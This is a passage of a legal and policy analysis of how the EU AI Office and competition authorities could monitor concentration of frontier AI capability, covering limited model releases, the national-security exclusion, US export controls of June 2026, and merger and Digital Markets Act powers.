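Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-known recent case of limited release. By April 2026, selected testers had a first version, Claude Mythos Preview. It isn't publicly clear whether any of them were in the EU, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission refused to say which model versions were available there. The summary of *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two testers, the American companies Dragos and Cisco. Cisco also does business in Europe. If Anthropic let Cisco's engineers in the EU use the model, it may have placed the model on the EU market, which would have required it to send the AI Office a Model Report. If it allowed access only in the United States, no report was due.

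There is no public sign that the AI Office could use Mythos Preview, and in May Anthropic had not yet offered the Commission access. The EU eventually got access to a later model, Mythos 5, in September, but it went to the cybersecurity agency ENISA, which does not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. ENISA might share its results with the AI Office, but neither has announced such an arrangement.

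A limited number of approved partners had been able to use Mythos 5 since June, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By 13 June, an American export order had led Anthropic to halt access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. Euronews covered the halt in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Constantin reported that Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview version while ENISA was "cut off", which could mean that ENISA lost either existing access or the prospect of getting it. The second meaning fits better with BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), whose title translates as "After five months of negotiations, the EU finally gets access to Claude Mythos 5".

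So for part of the summer, at least two American companies could use a model with exceptional hacking abilities while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, apparently could not. European officials knew about the model because Anthropic had announced it and was negotiating over it, but they couldn't test for themselves how far ahead it was. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access three months after the first partners received Mythos 5. By then, according to METR's estimate, a typical developer would already have had a better model in-house.

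Most of the talks took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can now demand access to a general-purpose model under Article 92 and fine a company that refuses. But a company that has kept a model out of the EU could reply that the Act does not apply to it, and the Commission would have to win that argument first or go back to negotiating. Letting officials test a model would probably not count as placing it on the market, since testing by a public body is hardly a commercial activity. A company could therefore cooperate without taking on any new duties.

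## Would the rules notice concentration in the hands of a state?

A government can gain an advantage in AI without owning an AI company. It can commission a model for its own use, buy a less restricted version of a public model, or decide who else may use a company's best model. The AI Office has little power to investigate any of this. The AI Act largely leaves defence and national security to the member states, and the Office's powers apply to providers, so it can't demand answers from a government.

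### What does Article 2(3) exclude?

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and must not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity. The exclusion extends to systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* page, which marks the amendments of 2026, shows no change to Article 2(3).

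The exclusion refers to "AI systems", the Act's term for products, and does not mention models. Two research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models". The legislators evidently named models where they meant to exclude them, so the natural reading is that a general-purpose model stays under the Act even when an army uses a product built on it. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by a company that sells compliance services, likewise says that when generative AI is used in classified settings, the Act doesn't cover the use but the model's provider keeps its duties.

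A member state could reply that the reasons for the exclusion apply equally to models. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military and defence uses. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state, and defence policy has a special character and is subject to international law. Neither reason depends on whether the army has a finished AI system or only a model. The general reservation also helps because it isn't limited to systems. The United States and China can't rely on it, since it protects only the powers of EU members.

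### One model sold to the public and to a ministry

Suppose a company sells a frontier model to the public in the EU and also licenses it to a member state's defence ministry, which builds it into a tool for analysing intelligence. The company has placed the model on the EU market, so it has the same duties as any other provider. The Act doesn't apply to the ministry's tool as long as the ministry uses it exclusively for defence or national security. Vogiatzoglou (2024) explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that if the police also used the tool for ordinary law enforcement, it would have to comply with the Act.

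The AI Office would therefore know a lot about the model but very little about how the ministry used it. This matters most if the ministry gets something other customers don't, such as a version that answers questions about cyberattacks that the public version refuses. Under Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Model Report describes the versions on the market "and/or used", including differences in their safeguards, so a signatory should mention the ministry's version. But the signatory could call it "a version for government customers", and the AI Office would then learn that somebody had privileged access, but not who they were or how many copies they could run.

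### A model built only for the ministry

Suppose the ministry's own staff train a frontier model that nobody else will use. The Act almost certainly gives the AI Office no way to find out. A public authority can be a provider only if it places the model on the market. *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, defines this as supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". A ministry that keeps its model to itself does not do this. Its own use could count as putting a system into service, but Article 2(3) excludes that system.

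The answer is less certain if a contractor trains the model and delivers it for payment. The contractor supplies a model commercially, even with only one customer. Under a literal reading of the Act, it would be a provider and would have to notify the Commission if the model met the compute threshold.

The contractor could try to avoid this by delivering a complete intelligence tool, since Article 2(3) excludes the tool. Even if it delivered only the model, the ministry could invoke the general reservation, which covers any entity that a member state entrusts with national-security work, and argue that notifying Brussels would reveal the size and timing of a secret defence project. The court's decision would depend on how it treated private companies that work for the state.

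If a foreign defence ministry or army, such as the Pentagon or the Chinese army, commissions a model for use at home, nobody places it on the EU market, so the contractor has no duties under the Act.

### Did the legislators depart from *Privacy International*?

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2020, in *Privacy International* (case C-623/17). British security agencies had obtained bulk communications data from telecoms companies. The British government argued that national security was outside EU law. The Court held that EU privacy law still applied, because the British rules required companies to hand over the data and EU law regulated how those companies handled it. That law would not have covered the agencies if they had collected the data themselves without imposing any duty on the companies.

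On the same day, the Court decided *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about similar French and Belgian rules. Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment to mean that the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity that involves no private company.

The legislators did depart from this approach for AI systems. A company that makes a surveillance system exclusively for a security agency has no duties under the Act for that system, because the exclusion in Article 2(3) applies no matter what type of entity carries out the activity. Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to a clause that member states tried to insert into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, in response to the Court's rulings. On this account, the wording arguably goes against the case law, which ranks above the Act.

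The history is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that the exclusion is invalid. In *Privacy International*, EU law already imposed duties on the companies, and a member state wanted to override those duties. The AI Act imposes no duties on companies for purely military systems, and EU legislators can usually choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. A challenger would have to show that the legislators were obliged to regulate military AI.

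For general-purpose models, the Court's approach helps the AI Office, because the Act imposes duties on their providers and doesn't expressly exclude military models. If a member state ordered a company not to answer the Office's questions about a model that the company also sold to the public, the Commission could cite *Privacy International* for the principle that a national-security purpose doesn't in itself release a company from EU law. The argument would be weaker against a contractor whose only customer was the ministry, since the general reservation explicitly covers entities working for the state.

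### What companies must disclose about government influence

Signatories of the Code report on outside influence, including from governments, in both the Framework (Measure 1.1) and the Model Report (Measure 7.2). Measure 7.2 requires less detail about input from governments than about input from independent evaluators. Signatories must describe "whether and how" evaluators' input informed the decision, but only "whether" input from other outside actors, such as governments, did. A company could therefore acknowledge outside input without naming the government or explaining what that government had asked for. The AI Office could at least follow up quickly, because even an interim Model Report must contain the information required by Measure 7.2.

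Measure 1.1 also leaves out influence that results from independent external evaluations. If a government tested a model and then asked the company to delay its release, the company might omit the arrangement from its Framework by arguing that the government had acted as an evaluator. If a government persuaded a company never to release a model, the company would not have to submit a Model Report.

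Measure 7.7 lets signatories redact a Model Report only where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it. The wording isn't limited to European laws, so American law could keep the AI Office from reading part of a report on an American model. But a company can't redact text just because a government would prefer it or a customer asked for discretion.

Officials can still learn from a visible redaction. If a company had blacked out most of its account of a release decision, they would know that a government had a legally protected interest in that decision. They could ask which law applied and check whether competitors under the same law had removed similar passages. They would have no such clue if the law also forbade the company to reveal that it had left anything out.

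### The American measures of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government used its influence over AI companies in three ways within four weeks. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so its officials could ask the companies questions but couldn't compel answers.

#### Early access for the government

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directed officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get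 it. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that the government tests models' cyber capabilities in a classified benchmarking process and helps choose the trusted partners.

One agency would give competing models the same classified benchmarks, so it could learn how far the best is ahead of the second best, at least at hacking. That gap is the hardest thing for a monitor of concentration to establish. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the government may share assessments with developers where appropriate, so a company might know its own score. But it probably couldn't pass a classified score on to Brussels, and Measure 7.7 would then allow the company to redact it.

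An EU regulator could have learned from the published order how the scheme was meant to work. To learn how it worked in practice, the regulator would have had to ask the developers whether they took part, which models the NSA had classified as covered, and whether the government had asked for changes. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

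#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was told to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

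The Commission responded within days. It was assessing the effect on European users and warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty.

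The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations first, clearing it to do so by 27 June, as the title of Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) indicates. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

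None of the AI Act's measures of a model would have detected this. Anthropic had the same owners on 13 June as on 11 June, and its models had the same training compute and capabilities, but in between a government had shown that it could decide who used them.

Anthropic published a statement the same day, so EU officials could learn what the government had ordered. They could not have learned the reasons from the company, which didn't fully know them. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and it said other public models could find the same software flaws. Even a formal request backed by fines would have obtained no more from the company. The Commerce Department knew the reasons, but Article 91 gives the Commission no power to question a foreign government.

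The AI Office had a claim to information about the model itself. Greenberg Traurig explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Europeans had access to it before losing it, so Anthropic, a signatory, should already have given the Office a Model Report covering it. The report describes a model's different versions, so it should also have mentioned Mythos 5, even if no European customer could use it.

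The withdrawal also happened to test how much European companies depended on the two models. They had a few hours' notice to switch to another model or do without. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search their software for hidden connections to the two models, which suggests that some didn't know where they were using them. Anthropic's records would show how many European customers switched to its older models, how many stopped using its services, and how many came back in July. Anthropic isn't asked for these figures in any of the standard documents.

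The order doesn't explain most of the EU's wait for Mythos 5. The Commission had confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), but ENISA did not have the model until 10 September. The export controls were in force for only 18 of the 101 days in between. By September there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

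#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had asked for this and that OpenAI had told the government who the partners were. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that they were American companies and organisations approved by the White House. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

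An EU official could have learned most of this from OpenAI's announcement. It mainly left out the list of partners, which the American government had. The AI Office would have needed that list even to know whether OpenAI already had to submit a Model Report, which depended on whether any partner used the model in the EU.

The Model Report should then have said that outside input had informed the decision to release the model. OpenAI would have struggled to justify redacting this, because Measure 7.7 applies only where a law requires secrecy, and the government had only made a request. The AI Office may therefore learn more about informal pressure than about a secret legal order, if companies describe the pressure candidly.

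#### Is this a licensing system?

The June executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not have imposed one without statutory authority, which the order doesn't invoke. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the events of June amount to involuntary licensing in practice, and the Center for American Progress agrees. The critics better describe how companies now behave, because after the government had forced one developer to withdraw its best models, a request to another was hard to refuse.

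The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it is more concerned about what secrecy would allow. A president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The Center doesn't allege that either has happened. Both would concentrate capability without changing any figure that companies report to the AI Office.

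### Chinese developers

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If a Chinese company offers a frontier model in the EU, the AI Office can request its documentation and test the model on the same terms as an American one. But the Office won't automatically learn of the Chinese government's influence, because providers report that information under the Code, which DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading Chinese developers have not signed.

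Officials could ask anyway if they tied the question to a duty. The provider of a systemic-risk model has to protect it against theft, so they could ask who outside the company can obtain its parameters. The company might reply that Chinese law forbids it to answer. The Code allows redactions, but that wouldn't help a company that hasn't signed it, so the Commission could treat the reply as a refusal and impose a fine. A company with little business in Europe might then leave the market, and the Office would lose what access it had.

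If a Chinese developer doesn't offer its model in the EU, or the Chinese state trains one for itself, the Office has no legal power to demand information about it, though it can test any model that is free to download. A count based only on what providers report would therefore tend to understate Chinese capability and make the American share look larger than it is.

### Should the exclusion stay?

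The main argument for the exclusion is that the EU has limited authority over national security, which the treaties leave to the member states. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Secrecy is also a practical concern, because an office in Brussels that held details of 27 countries' military models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

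The exclusion may also remove less AI from the AI Office's supervision than it seems to. Vogiatzoglou points out that security agencies may lack the money and skills to develop AI without industry, and that building a separate system just to avoid the Act may not be profitable. If so, most of the frontier AI that European governments use will run on commercial models that the AI Office already supervises. This is plausible for European ministries, given what frontier training costs. It is less reassuring when a supplier gives a government a special version, and it doesn't apply to the United States, where the leading suppliers are.

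Civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, fear that governments will stretch the national-security exclusion to cover activities such as border control. Member states have no common definition of national security. The EU Court of Justice distinguishes threats to national security, which are serious and either present or foreseeable, from the general, permanent risk of disorder, which belongs to public security. A developer can't easily apply that distinction when it puts a system on the market, because no one yet knows which threats the system will address.

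The AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would probably start in the army and the security services, where the AI Act does not apply (Article 2(3)). EU data protection law still covers some military and security work, particularly where the data come from private companies, but a data protection authority would learn whose data a system used without learning how capable the system was.

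The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Either reform would help the AI Office, which could then read published decisions and rely less on what companies chose to tell it.

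The Commission could make some improvements without new legislation. It could state in its guidelines that Article 2(3) does not exclude general-purpose models that a company also sells to the public. The AI Office could also ask the Code's signatories to name any government that influenced a release and to cite the law behind each redaction, since they have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance on the Act.

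Models that a ministry builds for itself would need a different arrangement. National parliaments have the authority over defence that the AI Office lacks, and their intelligence or defence committees could require ministries to report every model trained above the compute threshold. Governments that trusted each other could then share how many such models they have and roughly how much compute was used to train them, without revealing what the models are used for.

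## Do competition and platform rules show who controls AI?

The drafters of the Code of Practice left some risks to other laws, including the Digital Markets Act. On that view, the AI Office can leave it to competition officials to find out who owns an AI developer and who supplies its chips. Those officials can question many more companies than the AI Office can, but something has to trigger each of their powers:

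| Power | What triggers it | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust investigation | A suspected breach of competition law | Any company with relevant information |
| Sector inquiry | Signs that competition in an industry may be restricted | Any company with relevant information |
| Merger control | A large enough deal that changes who controls a business | The merging companies, and others with relevant information |
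| Digital Markets Act, Article 14 | A takeover planned by a designated gatekeeper | The gatekeeper |
| Digital Markets Act, market investigation | A question about which services or practices the law should cover | Any company with relevant information |

A large lead in AI capability triggers none of these powers by itself.

### Antitrust investigations and sector inquiries

The Commission enforces the EU's antitrust rules under Regulation 1/2003. The rules ban agreements that restrict competition and prohibit dominant companies from abusing their position. Investigators can demand contracts and internal documents and inspect offices without warning. Unlike the AI Office, they can also question companies that only invest in AI developers or rent them chips.

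Under these rules, a company that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act. But the Commission can impose a further penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to answer a binding demand. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. A long delay could therefore cost more than under the AI Act, which has no express daily penalties for model providers.

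In an antitrust case, each demand for information has to relate to a suspected breach. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice annulled demands sent to cement makers because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it suspected. A dominant position is legal as long as the company doesn't abuse it. A developer that built the best model by its own efforts and kept it in-house would probably have broken no antitrust rule, so investigators would have no case in which to ask about the model.

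A sector inquiry is better suited to monitoring concentration, because the Commission can study a whole industry without suspecting any particular company. Its inquiry into internet-connected consumer devices ran from July 2020 to January 2022. More than 200 companies answered questions and handed over more than 1,000 agreements. An inquiry into AI could collect investment agreements and cloud contracts in the same way. But if it also took 18 months, some of its findings could be out of date when published, since 16 labs overtook the original GPT-4 in less time than that.

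In January 2024 the Commission invited comments on competition in generative AI and sent questions to several large digital companies. These steps were milder than a sector inquiry into AI, which it does not appear to have opened.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has used compulsory questions to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. It can order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

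The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. They also had certain rights to be consulted, to control some decisions, or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had committed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The partners also shared discounted computing, intellectual property, and information about performance and finances.

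Officials need the contracts as well as a share register because of the spending commitments. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which must spend $3 billion of it on that company's cloud. The register and accounts would identify the cloud company as an investor and the developer as a large customer, but only the contract would show that the developer couldn't easily switch supplier. The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could raise the cost of switching and give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack.

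The study explained who might direct a developer more fully than any document the AI Office routinely receives. It did not test whose models were best or add up each company's computing power, and confidentiality rules limited what the staff could publish. Its account of the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI was also out of date nine months after it came out. In October 2025 the two companies announced a new agreement that left Microsoft with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

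### Merger control: OpenAI and Inflection

The EU Merger Regulation requires companies to notify the Commission of a deal and wait for its approval if the deal gives somebody lasting control of a business and the companies' sales are large enough. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence through shares, contracts or other means. The notification must explain who controls each company before and after the deal and include documents that the companies prepared for their boards, which gives the Commission more information about ownership than most EU authorities receive.

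In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. That June, Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, said it could not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. She announced further antitrust questions about exclusivity clauses in the two companies' agreement.

It was reasonable to ask whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The Commission's merger guidance accepts that dependence on a supplier can amount to control if the supplier also has a structural link to the company, such as shares, and Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its exclusive cloud supplier. Outsiders learned the Commission's answer but not the contract terms behind it. A yes or no also doesn't show how much influence an investor has short of control.

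British law has a lower threshold than control, called material influence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired control. An official who recorded only control would therefore treat the two companies as independent and miss Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which matters for monitoring concentration.

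The Commission concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was in substance a merger, because Microsoft hired most of the start-up's staff and licensed its technology. But the deal fell below the EU's thresholds, which require at least two of the companies to have EU sales of more than €250 million each, or €100 million under an alternative test. The thresholds don't include the purchase price, so a company can buy a start-up with few sales for billions without notifying the Commission.

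Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal anyway. They withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina/Grail* that member states cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The Commission therefore could not examine the deal, even though it had recognised the arrangement as a merger.

Some countries can call in smaller deals for review, which partly fills this gap. Italy used that power for the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips. It referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it in December 2024. This route works only if a national authority hears of a deal and has grounds to call it in.

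### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms are important gateways between businesses and their customers. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any merger it plans with another digital company before completing it, however small the target's sales. The gatekeeper describes the deal and the reasons for it, and gives its value and the companies' turnover. The Commission publishes a list of the deals and passes the information to national authorities, which can use it to request a merger review.

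The Digital Markets Act's merger-reporting rule is the closest thing in EU law to a running record of who is buying AI companies, but it covers only gatekeepers. At the end of 2025 these included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia. The rule also covers only deals that count as mergers, so a gatekeeper can buy a minority stake or sign an exclusive cloud contract without reporting it. The gatekeeper is the first to judge whether a deal counts. If it regards an arrangement like Microsoft's with Inflection as ordinary hiring, the Commission may first learn of the deal from press reports.

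#### The cloud investigations

The Commission opened three DMA investigations into cloud computing on 18 November 2025. In two of them, it examined whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as gateways even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). The thresholds are based partly on user numbers, which suit a social network better than a cloud service whose customers are companies.

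In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate both. Its announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), describes entrenched users, high switching costs and investment that seems to have outpaced competitors'. It also says that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the companies appeared to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

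These findings are directly relevant to dependence. The investigators could gather evidence from competitors and business users as well as from Amazon and Microsoft, and the Dutch competition authority helped them. But the announcement gives no figures, and the investigation concerned the cloud market in the EU, so it would not necessarily show how many chips OpenAI rents in Texas.

The final decisions have taken longer than expected. A draft decision was due for adoption in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). On 6 December, two unnamed sources still expected the designations, but the Commission had not confirmed them (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after designation. Both companies are already gatekeepers for other services, so designation would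 not give the Commission any new reports on their acquisitions.

The third investigation is into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services. It covers interoperability between clouds, bundling, limits on access to data and one-sided contracts, according to *Digital Markets Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission may update the duties as a result. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, wants the Commission to do so and to investigate Google's cloud too. Google Cloud has a smaller market share than AWS or Azure, but the group argues in *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* that its links to Google's search, video and AI businesses add to its power. That is a good reason to include it, because monitoring only the two largest clouds would leave out a company that makes its own chips, trains frontier models and has invested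 in Anthropic.

#### AI assistants

The DMA lists the types of service that can make a company a gatekeeper. Search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing are on the list, but AI models are not. A chatbot that connects users to other companies' services could probably count as a virtual assistant, yet by the end of 2025 the Commission had not designated any virtual assistants. The Commission can add a new type of service to the list only by proposing a change to the law.

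For now, the DMA applies to AI mostly through platforms that the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do. One concerns whether competing AI services get the same access to Android phone features as Google's Gemini. The other concerns the search data Google must share with competitors, including whether chatbot companies can receive it. These proceedings can show officials how Google's platforms help Gemini reach users, but they are poor evidence of capability because a company that controls the phone can win users with a weaker model.

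The Commission used antitrust law in a similar dispute over who can reach customers through WhatsApp. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta's decision to stop other companies from offering general AI assistants through WhatsApp's tools for businesses. Two months later it told Meta that it intended to order the company to restore access while the investigation continued.

### Can the AI Office share what it learns with competition officials?

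The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, which enforces the DMA jointly with the competition department. An official who reads a Model Report may therefore work close to colleagues investigating the same company's cloud contracts. Article 78 of the AI Act mainly determines whether they may share documents.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, the Commission and everyone else who applies the AI Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Another paragraph of the provision, reproduced in the guide *Article 78*, preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information, but it doesn't clearly create a new right to send AI Act documents to competition officials.

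The Act does provide for such exchanges elsewhere. Article 74(2) requires national authorities that supervise AI products to report every year to the Commission and national competition authorities any information of potential interest for competition law. The Act sets no equivalent duty for the AI Office's work on general-purpose models. Legislators may have left it out on purpose, or they may have seen no need for it because the Commission enforces both sets of rules.

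Older case law suggests a middle course. In the *Spanish Banks* case of 1992, the Court of Justice ruled that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's competition files as evidence in their own cases, but could treat it as a reason to open an investigation. If courts applied the same approach to the AI Act, the AI Office could tell competition officials that a cloud contract deserved attention. The officials would then have to demand the contract under their own powers, which would take some time but give them evidence they could safely use.

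Stricter rules apply once the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains for those proceedings, with some exceptions. Lawyers and experts whom a company hires to inspect the file may use what they read only in that case or in related cases under the AI Act. The regulation does not specify whether giving a document to another Commission department counts as disclosure.

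The duty to delete data makes it harder to measure change over time. In 2029, officials could use a company's compute figures from 2026 to see whether its lead had grown, but by then the Office might have had to delete them because it no longer needed them to check compliance. The Office could reduce this problem by calculating and keeping a few indicators each year, such as the number of developers whose training compute is close to that of the largest run.

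It is also hard for the AI Office to use information collected under competition law and the DMA. Regulation 1/2003 generally restricts officials to using information for the purpose for which they collected it. The DMA has a similar rule, but makes an exception that lets merger authorities use Article 14 reports on acquisitions. The exception does not mention the AI Act, so the AI Office might have to rely on the published list of acquisitions.

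Companies can waive confidentiality, as they often do when several authorities review the same merger. The AI Office could ask for a waiver whenever it obtains a cloud or investment contract, but a company with an exclusive deal to protect would have little reason to agree.

### What competition officials could still miss

Competition officials usually begin by defining a market and measuring each company's share of it. An unreleased model has no sales to measure, so officials would probably ask about it only if they were already investigating its developer and wanted evidence of future competition.

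Competition and platform rules could also miss influence that builds up through smaller ties, such as minority shareholdings and supply contracts. Suppose one fund owns 9% of each of three leading developers and receives confidential reports from all of them, while a single cloud company supplies most of their computing and can cut it off at 90 days' notice. Neither would necessarily control any of the developers in the legal sense. No one would have to notify a merger, and market statistics would show the three as independent competitors, even though the fund and the cloud company could between them strongly influence all three.

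These rules apply even less to governments. EU competition law covers bodies that engage in economic activity, so it generally doesn't cover a defence ministry that trains a model for its own use. An order like the American one of June 2026 changes who can use a model but involves no takeover or breach of competition law.

### Proposals for closing the gap

The Commission could open a sector inquiry into AI without new legislation. It could put the same questions to the leading developers, their main investors and their cloud suppliers, as the FTC did on a smaller scale. It would have to show that competition may be restricted, and its preliminary findings on the cloud would help. Companies would object to the cost of answering broad questions when nobody suspects them of anything. Still, an inquiry would give officials a baseline they don't have now.

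Because contracts and computing power change quickly, officials would also need regular updates. The EU could require each provider of a systemic-risk model to submit a short annual return covering:

- owners of more than 5% of its shares or votes, and anyone who can appoint or remove its directors;
- contracts that give another company exclusivity, early access to models or a say over releases;
- the total computing power it uses, owned and rented, and its largest suppliers;
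- how it divides that computing power between research, training and serving customers;
- outside organisations that can use a more capable or less restricted model than the public can.

A provider would also report major changes within a month. Its lawyers and finance staff should already have most of these facts, and perhaps one or two dozen companies would have to file the return. The AI Act would almost certainly need to be amended, since a routine return goes well beyond a request under Article 91.

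The most serious objection is security. A list of every leading developer's chips and suppliers would be valuable to spies and competitors, and American companies might refuse to tell Brussels about contracts with their own government. To limit the risk, providers could report computing power in broad bands, each twice as wide as the one below. A company with four times as much computing power as its nearest rival would still stand out. Bands would not help with contracts, which officials might have to inspect at the company's premises.

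Another objection is that companies already face too many overlapping duties. Hacker and colleagues, who call for closer coordination between the EU's digital laws, note that critics of these laws fear duplicated and conflicting risk assessments. A single report that both the AI Office and competition officials could use would answer part of this objection, because companies would not have to describe the same contract twice.

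#### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Legislators could add some of these duties to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which is already under discussion. The Commission proposed it in June 2026 to expand computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. According to its explanatory memorandum, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

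Article 15 of the proposal would have the Commission monitor the supply of computing capacity in the EU, the demand for it and the size of the shortfall. But it doesn't require data-centre operators to report anything, and the monitoring doesn't cover who owns or rents the capacity. It therefore wouldn't show whether the chips were shared among twenty companies or all held by one.

The proposal would collect better information from cloud companies that want to sell to public bodies. These companies would apply for one of four levels of "Union assurance", which measure how well a service is protected from foreign interference. For the upper three levels, a company would have to give independent auditors access to its premises and all relevant data, and report any change that might affect its status. Because foreign control affects eligibility, the files should contain evidence of who controls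 the cloud company, but they would not necessarily include the names of the AI developers that use its chips. National authorities would hold this evidence.

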